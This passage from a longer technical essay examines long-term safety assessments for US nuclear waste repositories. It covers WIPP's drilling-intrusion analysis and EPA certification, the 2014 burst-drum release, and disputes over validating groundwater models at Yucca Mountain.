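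The Code of Federal Regulations also requires DOE to assume a one in 100 chance each century that somebody mines all the potash at the site, or a 63 per cent chance over 10,000 years. In DOE's analysis, the ground above the mines subsides and lets groundwater move faster through the overlying rock, but the mines do not break into the waste.

### What comes up the hole

When a drill hits the waste, it immediately brings up whatever the bit cuts out or knocks loose from the sides of the hole. A bit 31 centimetres across removes about 0.076 square metres of a waste area of 110,000 square metres, or roughly seven ten-millionths of the waste. Since an R of 1 corresponds to one ten-thousandth of the radioactivity, each hole adds about 0.007 to R. Five holes add 0.035, and reaching 1 would take about 145. This estimate ignores radioactive decay and assumes the waste is evenly spread, but it shows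 why cuttings alone are unlikely to break the limit.

Gas and brine make the other releases harder to predict. Some brine seeps out of the salt into the rooms, where it corrodes the steel drums and produces hydrogen. Microbes that feed on the waste add carbon dioxide and methane. If the gas pressure exceeds 8 megapascals, about 80 times atmospheric pressure, the gas can push broken waste up a borehole, a process called spalling. It can also drive contaminated brine to the surface over hours or days. A 655-metre column of drilling mud exerts close to 8 megapascals at its base, so at lower gas pressures the weight of the mud keeps the waste down.

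A drill may also pass through the waste and strike pressurised brine in the rock below. The brine can rise into the repository, dissolve plutonium and carry it to the surface or into the Culebra, a rock layer above the salt that water moves through fairly easily. The contaminated brine may then flow sideways through the Culebra beyond the site boundary. Releases can continue long after drilling ends if the plugs in the hole decay, though DOE assumes no release through a hole with one continuous plug.

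### Assumptions about future people

EPA's general standards let DOE count on active control, such as guards and fences, for at most 100 years after disposal. This cap is one of several "assurance requirements", which EPA introduced to compensate for the uncertainty of projections over thousands of years. The cap has little effect on the calculated releases, because 100 years is only 1 per cent of the 10,000-year period they cover.

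DOE must also assume that future drillers use the methods that were common in the Delaware Basin when it applied for certification. EPA adopted this rule "to prevent endless speculation" and to keep the analysis close to conditions at WIPP. DOE also uses current oil and gas drilling to represent drilling for whatever resources people may want later. The assumption about methods could overstate the risk, since better instruments might reveal the waste before a drill reaches it, or understate it, since a new method might bring up more waste.

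The Code of Federal Regulations treats occasional, accidental drilling for natural resources as the most severe intrusion DOE has to consider, and it excludes drilling for the waste itself. In guidance also published in the Code, EPA argues that it is most useful to analyse intrusions that the choice of site, the design or warnings could realistically reduce, and that these measures would do little to stop somebody who knew about the plutonium and wanted it. The exclusion is sensible for comparing designs, but it means that the probability curve omits deliberate drilling for the waste, which is a real possibility.

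### Warning markers for 10,000 years

Before EPA settled on the historical drilling rate, DOE planned to base the rate on expert judgement. For *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*, Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth (1991) asked four teams of four specialists how societies near the site might develop over 10,000 years. One team published its scenarios as *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* (Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues), which was meant to help the designers of warning markers. *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments* describes how DOE intended to calculate an intrusion rate that changed over time by combining such forecasts with the chances that markers would survive and deter people.

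Two further panels, whose members included an astronomer, a linguist, an anthropologist and an artist, then considered the markers themselves. Trauth, Hora and Guzowski (1993), in *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion*, set out their advice:

- DOE should mark the site, and the messages should be truthful and informative.
- The system should have several components and combine words, pictures and scientific diagrams.
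- Messages should range from simple to detailed.
- The materials should have little value to anyone who might take them away.
- Countries should cooperate to preserve knowledge of where nuclear waste lies.

The panels expected markers to become less effective with time, and thought that much would depend on who was digging and what technology their society had.

DOE still wanted credit for such measures in its calculations. In *Effectiveness of Passive Institutional Controls in Reducing Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (1996), Trauth, Guzowski and colleagues argued that markers, records, archives and government ownership would together discourage drilling. DOE's application accordingly used lower drilling rates for the first 700 years (EPA, *CARD 33*, 1998). DOE asked EPA to accept a 99 per cent reduction in the likelihood of intrusion during that time.

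EPA refused the credit, although its rules allowed some in principle. Its stated reason was that DOE had not obtained the figure through the formal elicitation of expert judgement that EPA had expected. That reason did not imply that markers would fail.

The refusal made little difference to the expected number of drilling hits. Cutting the drilling rate by 99 per cent between years 100 and 700 would have reduced that number by only about 6 per cent. The effect on releases could have been somewhat larger, because the waste is more radioactive in the early centuries.

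DOE must still build the markers. Its application left many details open for up to a century after closure, so EPA told it to submit a schedule for putting them up as soon as possible after closure and to show that it could build them. By 2022 DOE had submitted nothing under this condition, and it does not have to until its last application before closure.

### A rejected model with acceptable numbers

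An independent panel reviewed the conceptual models behind DOE's calculations and found the one for spalling inadequate, because it left out some ways in which gas could push solid waste to the surface. DOE ran more experiments and built a more detailed model of the physical process. The original model always predicted larger releases than the new one, so the panel accepted the original figures as reasonable and probably too high, although it still thought the original model described the repository poorly.

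EPA agreed with the panel on both points. An overestimate that stays below the limit is enough to show compliance, so this is a fair solution for that purpose. But the conclusion that it is an overestimate depends on the second model. If both models omit the same mechanism, comparing them would not reveal the omission.

### The critics' scenarios

One critic pointed out that some companies drill with air or foam instead of mud. Air and foam press down less on the waste, so gas at lower pressure can lift it. Another critic used one of DOE's computer programs to calculate releases from air drilling, and they were several orders of magnitude larger than DOE's. EPA rejected this calculation because the program was valid only for drilling with mud, as its programmer confirmed.

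EPA also took a random sample of drilling records and estimated, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 1.65 per cent of wells in the basin were drilled with air. None of the sampled wells were drilled through the salt with air. EPA concluded that air drilling was not current practice and that DOE could leave it out.

The argument that air drilling is rare is weaker than it looks over 10,000 years. If five boreholes hit the waste and each has a 1.65 per cent chance of being air-drilled, the chance that at least one is air-drilled is about 8 per cent. EPA gave a better answer by modelling air drilling anyway. The modelled releases were less than a tenth of the limits, so compliance did not depend on drillers using mud.

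Another objection came from an accident in the Rhodes-Yates oil field, about 65 kilometres east of WIPP. An oil operator called Hartman was drilling through the same salt formation when brine burst into his well. A court found that the brine had come from a borehole more than a mile away, where water had been injected for years to force out oil. Critics feared that injection near WIPP could flood the repository. When Bredehoeft and Gerstle modelled this, they calculated releases above the limits.

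The modellers assumed that all the brine entered a single layer of rock only a few feet thick and that fractures stayed open for three kilometres or more, which EPA considered highly unrealistic. EPA obtained similar flows in two cases but could not reproduce the most severe ones, because the modellers had not documented some essential details. EPA also made DOE repeat its own analysis with more pessimistic assumptions about the geology, and the effect on the repository was small.

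EPA estimated that the chance of the necessary chain of failures at any one injection well was between 1 in 56,889 and 1 in 667 million. That range spans a factor of more than 10,000, so it is weak evidence, and EPA relied mainly on the small calculated effect. EPA's *CARD 33* (2010) quotes a provision that DOE need not analyse how companies recover oil or gas after drilling a future borehole, so the analysis also leaves out injection wells drilled centuries from now.

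Public comments did correct EPA on carbon dioxide injection. EPA had accepted DOE's claim that nobody in the basin injected the gas to recover oil, but then found that companies did so in the Texas part of the basin. A deliberately pessimistic calculation showed little chance of the gas reaching the repository.

Other critics argued that water had dissolved channels through the rock above WIPP, which would let plutonium escape faster than DOE calculated. EPA agreed that such channels exist west of the site but found no sign of them in well tests at the repository. An almost continuous crust of calcium carbonate, more than half a million years old, covers the site. If much water had soaked through, it would have dissolved the crust, and if the rock underneath were dissolving, the crust should have collapsed in places. The crust is stronger evidence than the well tests alone because it has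 lasted 50 times longer than the period DOE had to assess.

### Certification with four conditions

EPA also had DOE rerun the whole performance assessment with parameter values that EPA had changed. One was the rate at which steel corrodes, a process that produces hydrogen and so raises the gas pressure. DOE had assumed rates between zero and 0.5 micrometres a year. A critic complained that DOE had used its measured rate as the top of this range when it should have used it as the middle. EPA replied that the tests used brine that was less alkaline than it expected in the repository, where DOE would pack magnesium oxide around the waste. EPA nevertheless doubled the maximum rate to allow for other uncertainties, and WIPP still met the limits.

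EPA attached four conditions to the certification, one of which concerned the markers. Two others required EPA to approve quality assurance and waste measurement at each site that sent waste. At first EPA approved only certain debris from Los Alamos National Laboratory, because no other site had shown that its controls worked.

The remaining condition concerned the barriers between panels, which are groups of waste rooms. DOE had proposed four designs without choosing one, and EPA required the most robust, to be built with concrete mixed with brine. DOE did not use that design, and by 2022 the approved closures consisted of crushed salt and steel bulkheads.

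### Recertification every five years

DOE must apply to EPA for recertification every five years for as long as it operates WIPP. EPA recertified the site in 2006, 2010 and 2017, and most recently in May 2022. Congress exempted these decisions from court review, so opponents cannot sue over them as Nevada did over the standards for Yucca Mountain. EPA can modify, suspend or revoke the certification if conditions change.

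For the 2022 decision, EPA disagreed with several of DOE's assumptions, including the share of future boreholes that would have a continuous plug. DOE had raised this share from 4 to 40 per cent, which greatly reduced the calculated releases. It got the higher figure by counting only boreholes in a potash-mining district where the rules require such plugs. But drillers can get a waiver where there is no potash worth mining, as at WIPP, and about 60 per cent of the plugged boreholes in the district had no continuous plug. EPA told DOE to go back to the earlier method.

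EPA also found that errors in the chemical database made americium and one form of plutonium seem about ten times less soluble than they are. DOE had assumed that half the plutonium would be in a less soluble form, although the evidence increasingly favoured the more soluble one. It had also underestimated how much plutonium could travel on colloids, tiny particles suspended in the brine.

EPA ran DOE's models with its own input values. The results below are the values of R on the mean curve that have a one in ten and a one in a thousand chance of being exceeded.

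| Calculation | One in ten (limit 1) | One in a thousand (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|
| DOE's application | 0.069 | 0.75 |
| Earlier method for plugs | 0.079 | 0.90 |
| Corrected solubility | 0.078 | 1.19 |
| Corrected solubility and colloids | 0.095 | 1.24 |
| The same, with all plutonium in the more soluble form | 0.117 | 1.52 |
| All of EPA's changes | 0.167 | 1.77 |

Correcting the solubility raised the one-in-ten release by 14 per cent and the one-in-a-thousand release by 58 per cent. This would be expected if the more common, smaller releases are mostly solid cuttings and the rare large ones come up as brine. With all the changes combined, both releases more than doubled but were still about a sixth of the limits.

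EPA thought even these figures were too high. DOE had abandoned part of the repository after an accidental release in 2014, and its model treated the empty passages there as staying open for 10,000 years, although the salt should gradually close them. This pessimistic assumption offset some of the optimistic ones without correcting them, and EPA told DOE not to use the application as a baseline for later comparisons without adjusting it.

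EPA also criticised how DOE updated the drilling rate. Most boreholes with no recorded depth turn out to be deep, but DOE counts them as shallow until the paperwork arrives, so new deep drilling enters the safety case late.

In August 2023, EPA agreed that DOE could submit its next application five years after EPA declared the previous one complete, so it is due in late November 2026. DOE has also asked to add two replacement panels, and EPA's *WIPP News* reported in late 2024 that the agency was still reviewing the request. If the new panels increase the total area of waste, they will increase the expected number of drilling hits.

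## The 2014 release at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

On the evening of 14 February 2014, a single drum that had been underground at WIPP for two weeks burst and spread plutonium and americium through the repository. A little of both reached the open air. DOE had been burying waste at WIPP since March 1999. After the release, it abandoned part of the repository and did not bury waste there again until January 2017.

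### A truck fire and a burst drum

WIPP was already shut that evening because of a fire nine days earlier. On 5 February, a 29-year-old salt-hauling truck caught fire underground, probably when hydraulic fluid or diesel touched its hot catalytic converter, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Operating Experience Summary* (2014). The 86 workers in the mine got out, but six went to hospital with smoke inhalation and seven more were treated at the site. A board appointed by a senior department official published its investigation that March as the department's *Underground Salt Haul Truck Fire at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014). The fire had no known connection with the drum.

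Nobody was underground when the drum burst, according to an interview in Statecraft, *How to Salvage a Nuclear Waste Facility*. Sensors detected radioactivity in the exhaust air, and the ventilation system began filtering it, but some of the air leaked past the filters. Tracy, Dustin and Ewing (2016) report in a *Nature* commentary, *Reassess New Mexico's nuclear-waste repository*, that contamination spread 900 metres from the exhaust shaft. Twenty-one workers received low doses, the highest about equal to that from a chest X-ray. CEMRC, a university centre that monitors the area, also described the release as small.

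Tracy and colleagues put the release at about 100 millicuries. DOE's investigators gave that figure for the exhaust air before it reached the filters, so less than that escaped. For scale, 100 millicuries is a thousandth of the plutonium-239 that EPA would let a repository with one unit of waste release over 10,000 years, although that long-term limit does not apply to accidents during operation.

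The accident did much more damage to the repository than to people. When DOE hoped to resume some work by early 2016, it estimated that restoring WIPP would cost $500 million. New Mexico did not approve the reopening until December 2016 (Skinner, 2016, *New Mexico officials approve re-opening nuclear waste site*), so the final cost was probably higher.

### Why the drum heated up

The waste came from purifying plutonium for nuclear weapons at Los Alamos, where workers first packed it in a drum around 1985. According to slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, workers repacked the drum's contents into two new drums on 4 December 2013, and one of these, drum 68660, went into a room at WIPP on 31 January 2014 and burst 14 days later.

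A technical team working for DOE found that the drum's contents were chemically incompatible (U.S. Department of Energy, 2015). The drum held nitrate salts, a wheat-based cat litter that soaked up liquid, and a chemical for neutralising acid. The nitrates could supply oxygen for the litter to burn. Los Alamos estimated that the litter and sodium nitrate alone react at about 300 °C, but that adding acids and metals could lower this to about 60 °C.

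The team concluded that the drum had undergone thermal runaway, in which a reaction produces heat faster than its surroundings can absorb it. A drum loses heat roughly in proportion to how much warmer it is than the room. The speed of the reaction rises much more steeply with temperature, roughly as

e^(−E / 8.314T)

where T is the absolute temperature and E is the energy barrier that the reacting molecules have to overcome. With an illustrative barrier of 100,000 joules per mole and a room at 25 °C, a drum that warms from 30 °C to 60 °C loses heat seven times as fast but produces it about 36 times as fast. In drum 68660, gas built up until it forced the lid off, and the hot material that escaped reacted further with the air or with other things in the room.

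Los Alamos could explain the reactions "but not initiation". One possible cause is the drum's vent, which failed to relieve the pressure. Savannah River National Laboratory, another DOE laboratory, modelled the drum in a 2022 review and found that restricted venting could have led to the runaway reaction. If so, the contents of drum 68660 need not have been unusual for waste that Los Alamos had treated in this way, and other drums from the same waste stream might also have burst if their vents had clogged.

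### How cat litter got into the waste

Los Alamos had previously used inorganic litter, which is made of minerals and does not burn. Investigators found that the laboratory switched to organic litter because of a mistake in transcribing a technical manual in 2012. A chemist should then have checked whether the new absorbent was safe with nitrates, but the investigation that Tracy and colleagues quote found "no evidence that any type of technical evaluation occurred". Somebody at Los Alamos had raised the incompatibility while packing was under way, so the laboratory had the knowledge it needed to prevent the accident.

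Staff at WIPP had little chance of catching the mistake, because they received closed drums and relied on the accompanying paperwork. Even after the accident, DOE's technical team found that the records did not fully document how workers had treated the waste in drum 68660. EPA's early approval of the laboratory's controls for certain debris did not guarantee that the laboratory would properly handle a different kind of waste 15 years later.

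Los Alamos also had a June 2014 deadline to dispose of 3,706 cubic metres of waste stored above ground. Two days after the truck fire, officials were still optimistic about meeting it, according to Nartker and Fletcher (2014). The deadline gave managers a reason to keep drums moving rather than stop for a chemical review. But it is only circumstantial evidence that time pressure contributed to the error, since people also make transcription mistakes when nobody is hurrying them.

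WIPP had failings of its own. The board that investigated the escape of radioactive material published its findings in April 2014 as the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) report *Phase 1 Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*. According to East Idaho News' *Federal Investigators Issue Report on Radiation Leak at US Waste Dump*, the board partly blamed a "failure to fully understand, characterize, and control the radiological hazard", along with poor maintenance and management. Tracy and colleagues think that 15 years of successful operation had made the staff complacent. Although DOE had appointed the board, it criticised federal staff as well as contractors.

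### An accident with odds of one in 10,000

Before WIPP opened, DOE estimated the chance of such an accident at between one in 10,000 and one in a million for each year of operation. This range comes second-hand from a newspaper's review of DOE records, described in Inkstain's *Stuff I wrote elsewhere* (2014).

WIPP had then been operating for about 15 years. If the annual chance of an accident was one in 10,000, the chance of an accident in that time was about 1 in 670, and if it was one in a million, about 1 in 67,000. DOE may have been very unlucky, but its estimate was more likely wrong. An outsider in 1999 might have been 95 per cent confident in the figure of one in 10,000, and given the other 5 per cent to the possibility that DOE's analysts had missed something and the true chance was one in 50 a year. After one accident in 15 years, that outsider should be about 90 per cent confident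 that the analysts had missed something.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the analysts, because an operational safety analysis covers many kinds of accident. If it covered 100 independent kinds, each with odds of one in 10,000 a year, there would be a 14 per cent chance of at least one of them in 15 years. Whichever accident happened would have had very low estimated odds, even if every estimate was correct.

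The investigations still give a specific reason to distrust the estimate. Failure rates for properly packed drums do not apply to drums packed by a faulty procedure, and one faulty procedure can affect hundreds of drums. An analyst who treats drum failures as independent will underestimate the risk, even with good data on individual drums.

### Operational safety and long-term safety

The accident did not test the 10,000-year calculation, which covers the repository after closure. The ventilation that carried the contamination to the surface will be gone by then, and DOE expects the creeping salt to crush the drums anyway, so a drum that bursts early makes little difference to the calculated releases.

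But both analyses assumed that the waste matched its paperwork, and the accident showed that it might not. How much such a mistake matters over 10,000 years depends on the kind of mistake. In the undisturbed case, DOE relies so heavily on the salt that, according to Tracy and colleagues, it treats the form and composition of the waste as unimportant. If somebody drills into the repository, composition matters because it affects how much gas forms and how much plutonium dissolves. Even then, the releases depend mainly on the combined contents of many drums.

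If 1,000 of 200,000 drums contain twice as much organic material as recorded, and the drums are otherwise alike, the total is only 0.5 per cent higher than recorded, which would hardly affect the long-term calculation. If every drum contains a fifth more than recorded, the total is 20 per cent higher, and the whole error enters the calculation. Operational safety is different, because one badly packed drum can be enough to close the site. The accident is therefore weak evidence against the calculated long-term releases, but it is a good reason to check the waste records for errors that affect many drums in the same direction.

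### The Stanford case for a new assessment

Tracy and colleagues, all at Stanford University, wanted DOE to reassess its confidence in WIPP's long-term safety. They agreed with DOE that the accidents need not compromise the repository's long-term performance. They were concerned less by the accidents' severity than by the failure to anticipate them, because nobody will be able to monitor the waste or correct a mistake after closure. In Stanford News' *Buried nuclear waste risky, say Stanford experts*, Ewing says the accidents illustrate how hard it is to predict the repository's behaviour over 10,000 years.

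This general argument has limited force because predicting whether workers will follow a packing procedure is very different from predicting how salt will flow. The more specific objections are stronger, and they would apply even if the drum had never burst.

One objection is that DOE's assessment assumed too little drilling. It used the region's 100-year average, which by then had risen to 67.3 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. Tracy and colleagues calculated that the average for 2002–12 would give 148, and wrote that this more than doubled the risk of intrusion. With the waste area of the 1996 design, the expected number of boreholes through the waste would rise from about seven to 16. The chance of at least one hit would barely change, because it is already about 99.9 per cent. If each hole adds about 0.007 to R through cuttings, as estimated earlier for the 1996 design,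 16 holes would add only 0.11, against a limit of 1. The extra holes matter more for brine releases, which are harder to predict. But the drilling rate during a ten-year boom is also a poor basis for predicting the next 10,000 years.

The other main objection concerns chemistry. Microbes may turn plastic and other organic waste into carbon dioxide, which makes plutonium more soluble in brine. DOE packs magnesium oxide around the waste to absorb the gas, and assumes in its calculations that none remains. The 31,000 tonnes of magnesium oxide that Tracy and colleagues mention could in principle absorb about 34,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. They doubt whether the reaction will go to completion everywhere, since each type of waste creates its own chemical conditions. This objection is the most closely related to the accident, where DOE also relied on an assumption about how a mixture of materials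 would behave.

### Weapons plutonium and the release limit

Tracy and colleagues wanted the reassessment before DOE decided whether to send far more plutonium to WIPP. In August 2015, an expert panel had recommended diluting 34 tonnes of plutonium from dismantled weapons with a classified mixture and burying it there. The panel described the mixture as inert, but Tracy and colleagues replied that few materials stay inert for thousands of years, particularly when radiation from the plutonium damages them.

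WIPP was due to contain about 12 tonnes of plutonium at closure, and the proposal would have raised the total to 46. The repository would have needed 15 per cent more capacity, and its larger size would have made drillers more likely to hit it.

EPA's release limits are poorly suited to judging how such a change affects safety, because they rise with the amount of waste. The 34 tonnes would contain about 2.1 million curies, or roughly two additional units, and the permitted release of plutonium-239 would rise by about 210 curies. If future drillers brought up the same fraction of the waste as before, R would stay the same even though they would bring up nearly four times as much plutonium. R could even fall where the brine is already saturated with plutonium.

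The plan to dispose of weapons plutonium at WIPP continued after the repository reopened. Tracy (2025), in *Sociotechnical risks posed by the geologic disposal of weapons plutonium*, still questioned whether WIPP could safely contain the plutonium. In May 2025, the president ordered DOE to halt the programme, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina.

### What DOE and EPA changed

DOE told its critics that the accidents did not compromise long-term performance. *DOE Still Likes Rock Salt for Nuclear Waste Storage* (Harvey and Schneidmiller, 2016) reports that DOE was also defending rock salt against separate research that questioned its safety. Doubts about the salt bear more directly on the 10,000-year calculation than a burst drum does, because DOE relies on salt more than on any other barrier.

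EPA recertified WIPP in 2017 and 2022 despite the accident. In 2022, however, it found fault with DOE's drilling data and plutonium solubility figures, two subjects the Stanford researchers had also raised. The critics were right that some of DOE's assumptions were too optimistic, but for the waste EPA assessed, the margin was large enough to cover the errors it found.

After the release, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) stopped the mixing of incompatible chemicals in drums and revised its operational safety analysis to reflect the investigators' findings. An outside panel, the WIPP Site Incident Independent Review Team, reviewed the investigations and the plans to prevent a similar accident. DOE also kept filtering the exhaust air continuously, which reduced the airflow underground, and began building a larger filtered ventilation system. It at first authorised the restart only for waste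 that workers can handle without heavy shielding.

The contamination also changed the repository DOE must assess for the long term. Associated Press reported in *Feds Plan To Seal Part Of Nuke Waste Repository* (2016) that DOE planned to close off the south end, partly because the ground there was becoming unstable. This would take about 60 per cent of the contaminated area out of use. The closure also left the empty passages that complicated the 2022 recertification. Before the accident, DOE had expected to fill the last panel between 2030 and 2035, according to the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico in *WIPP Sold With a 10,000 Year Guarantee*.

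## Yucca Mountain and whether long-term models can be validated

At WIPP, EPA could replace a doubtful drilling rate or solubility with a better one and run the model again. A more general objection to performance assessments is that nobody can show such a model to be true, whatever its inputs. Yucca Mountain is a good test of this objection because DOE modelled the ridge for about two decades, and in that time it had to change its account of how water moves through the rock and redesign the repository.

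### Verification, validation and confirmation

Modellers in repository programmes often call a computer code verified if it solves its equations correctly, and a model validated if it describes the real site well enough. In 1986, DOE defined validation more ambitiously, as showing that the code or model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) quotes this definition and argues that nobody can establish this for rock and groundwater.

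To verify a statement is to show that it is true. "Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" argues that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing left out can affect the result. In its example, a person promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the person is out because of a death in the family. The promise was honest but did not cover everything that could happen.

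A model of a site is always open in this sense. Hydrologists measure how easily water passes through small volumes of rock, then assign values to blocks that may be kilometres across. More drilling doesn't solve this, because the holes can change the flow, and measuring everything would mean mining out the rock. The data depend on assumptions too. Geochemists often assume that minerals have reached equilibrium with the water around them because they lack data on reaction rates.

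Comparing the model with observations helps less than one might expect. If the two disagree, the fault may be in the main idea or in any of the supporting assumptions. If they agree, a different model might agree equally well. For example, the water table under a hill may be high because a lot of rain soaks in or because the rock lets water out slowly. In a simple model, its height depends only on

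R ÷ K

where R is the rate at which rain soaks in and K measures how easily water flows through the rock. If R and K are both ten times higher, the model predicts the same water level in every borehole, but groundwater moves ten times faster and so does anything dissolved in it.

Two errors in a model may cancel, so that the faulty model looks correct. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, someone who says they will stay home and work on a paper if it rains might also do so on a sunny day, so finding them at home working doesn't prove that it rained.

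Modellers usually calibrate a groundwater model by adjusting its unknown inputs until it reproduces the measurements. Some hold back part of the data to test the calibrated model. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model typically fails that test and needs more adjustment, so the second set of data becomes part of the calibration. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". Even a model that fits every past measurement can make wrong predictions, because the site may change and errors too small to notice over a decade can become large over millennia.

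They conclude that observations can confirm a model only to a degree. Observations that agree with a model make it more probable, especially if they are numerous and varied, and they can come from laboratory tests, underground tests and natural analogues. In their view, models are most useful for showing which measurements to make next and for challenging what people already believe. They mention, without arguing for it, that the same may be true of biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

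The logic is hard to fault, but it applies to every empirical science, so it can't be used to tell a good repository from a bad one. American law also requires only a reasonable expectation, not proof. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to calling a model "validated" than to licensing a repository. A critic of a particular repository also needs to know how often such models fail, and how badly.

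### Surprises and value judgements

Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, had already examined models of an aquifer in South Dakota, a valley in California and bedded salt in New Mexico, the kind of rock that contains WIPP. They concluded that validation was "a futile objective" and that hydrologists should stop using the word, though they still thought models valuable. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five cases in which hydrologists later compared a model's forecasts with what happened. None of the five models had made accurate predictions, and modellers had calibrated several of them on records too short to show the range of natural conditions.

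Many of these failures came from the conceptual model, the modellers' basic idea of how the site behaves. Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, defines a "surprise" as new data that make the prevailing conceptual model untenable. From limited evidence, he estimates that such surprises occur in 20 to 30 per cent of model analyses. He sees no ready remedy except to collect as much data as possible, by different methods, and to stay open to a complete change of view.

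The estimate could be too high, because hydrologists may be more likely to re-examine a model that has gone wrong. It could also be too low, because follow-up studies typically cover years or decades and a model may fail only after centuries. If a safety case depended on four independent conceptual models, each with a 25 per cent chance of a surprise, the chance of at least one surprise would be 68 per cent. Some surprises would make the repository look safer, so this figure is not the chance that the repository is unsafe.

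The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who co-wrote the 1994 paper, raised a different objection in her book *Burying Uncertainty* (1993). She argued that assessors of Yucca Mountain had to make many value judgements that looked purely technical, such as how far to extrapolate from a short test and whether a lack of evidence for a hazard justified ignoring it. More data would not settle these judgements. She thought the uncertainties were too great to justify permanent disposal at that time, and preferred to keep the waste in monitored, retrievable storage for about a century.

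### Water in a dry mountain

Scientists historically thought that little or no water percolates to the water table in arid regions, according to *Are Arid Regions Always that Appropriate for Waste Disposal?* (2020). Yucca Mountain receives about 170 millimetres of rain a year. EPA acknowledged that nobody could reliably measure how much of it soaked deep into the mountain. The estimates therefore came from indirect field tests and models.

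*Development of the Conceptual Model of Unsaturated Zone Hydrology at Yucca Mountain*, by Flint, Flint and colleagues, traces how estimates of water flow through the mountain changed. Planners first considered putting the repository below the water table, but the groundwater there was warm and flowed easily through fractures. In 1982, government geologists proposed using the drier rock above the water table. In 1983, Scott and colleagues estimated that about 6 millimetres of water entered the mountain each year, 3 per cent of the rainfall they assumed, and that it flowed through fractures in the repository rock.

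In 1984, Montazer and Wilson put the figure between zero and 4.5 millimetres. Their analysis also implied that fractures would carry water only when the solid rock between them was nearly saturated, so most of the water would have to move slowly through its pores. Later modellers assumed even less water. *PACE-90 water and solute transport calculations* used rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 millimetres a year. At the highest rate, significant amounts of radioactive material reached the water table over 100,000 years, but very little did in the first 10,000.

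The route makes an enormous difference to the travel time. For water moving evenly through the pores,

travel time = depth × water content ÷ yearly flow

Water takes 60,000 years to pass through 300 metres of rock, assuming an illustrative water content of 10 per cent and a flow of 0.5 millimetres a year. With a flow of 6 millimetres a year, it takes 5,000 years. In open fractures, which hold very little water, it might take only decades.

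By the late 1990s the evidence pointed to much more water. *Evolution of the conceptual model of unsaturated zone hydrology at Yucca Mountain* lists models based on shallow boreholes, rock temperatures, pockets of trapped water, and nuclear-test fallout found deep in the mountain. DOE's 1998 assessment used an average rate of about 9 millimetres a year in one part of the repository, 18 times the highest rate in the 1990 exercise. The rock's pores could not carry that much water, so water had to be flowing through the fractures.

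This was a surprise in Bredehoeft's sense, and it concerned the process on which the choice of site largely depended. Flint and colleagues think the simple model of 1983 was perhaps closer to the view held in 2000 than any model in between. DOE had also stopped most fieldwork from 1986 until late 1991 because of concerns about quality assurance, which probably helped keep the mistaken model in use.

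### The chlorine-36 dispute

The traces of weapons tests were chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine. Cosmic rays constantly produce a little of it, and nuclear tests in the Pacific in the 1950s and early 1960s produced far more. Rain carried it into the ground. If chlorine-36 from the tests turned up at repository depth, some water must have travelled there in about 50 years.

Scientists at Los Alamos looked for bomb fallout in the walls of the exploratory tunnel. They measured the ratio of chlorine-36 to all chlorine, which is about 500 in a million billion in recent natural rainwater at the site. Rain in the last ice age had ratios up to about 1,100, so they took anything above 1,250 as a sign of fallout. According to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2006), 37 of their 288 samples (13 per cent) exceeded this threshold, at depths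 of 200 to 300 metres. The team had targeted faults and similar features, which supplied about a third of the samples, so the 13 per cent is not an estimate of how much of the mountain contains young water.

The finding also mattered legally, because DOE's siting rules would have disqualified the site if groundwater took less than 1,000 years to travel from the repository to the accessible environment along a significant path. The chlorine had travelled down to the repository, not away from it, so it was only indirect evidence about that travel time. DOE replaced the rules for Yucca Mountain in 2001.

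DOE asked the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) to work with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to check the result. They drilled 50 new boreholes across two zones where Los Alamos had found high ratios. At first Livermore ground the rock too much, which released old chloride from inside it with a ratio of only about 45. This old chloride can easily hide the signal. If the water in the rock has a ratio of 1,500, the mixture falls below the threshold once 17 per cent of the chloride comes from the rock itself.

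The laboratories then agreed on a gentler method, soaking each sample in water for an hour. USGS and Livermore tested 34 samples from around the Sundance fault and found no bomb chlorine. If 13 per cent of such samples contained it, the chance of finding it in none of the 34 would be about 1 per cent, assuming the samples were independent. But when Los Alamos tested rock from a short side tunnel at the same fault, it again found high ratios, while USGS and Livermore did not.

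*Bomb-Pulse Chlorine-36 at the Proposed Yucca Mountain Repository Horizon* describes a later attempt by the University of Nevada. One of the samples exceeded the threshold, and another from the same fault fell just short. The researchers ran out of time to repeat the measurement and could not explain why the earlier laboratories had disagreed.

| Samples | Ratio (in a million billion) |
|---|---|
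| Threshold for bomb fallout | 1,250 |
| USGS and Livermore, 34 samples around the Sundance fault | 137 to 615 |
| USGS and Livermore, six samples from the side tunnel | 226 to 717 |
| Los Alamos, seven samples from the side tunnel | 1,016 to 8,558 |
| University of Nevada, two samples from the Drill Hole Wash fault | 1,160 and 1,590 |
| University of Nevada, one sample from the Sundance fault | 920 |

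Contamination may explain the high values. Rock cuttings from an earlier surface borehole had ratios up to 27,040, more than global fallout seemed able to explain, and crews had previously used the drilling equipment near a contaminated nuclear rocket test site. But Los Alamos also found bomb chlorine, at lower levels, in solid core from that borehole. Livermore and Los Alamos got matching results when both processed extracts that USGS had prepared, so the disagreement probably arose in collecting, crushing or soaking the rock, not in the measuring instruments.

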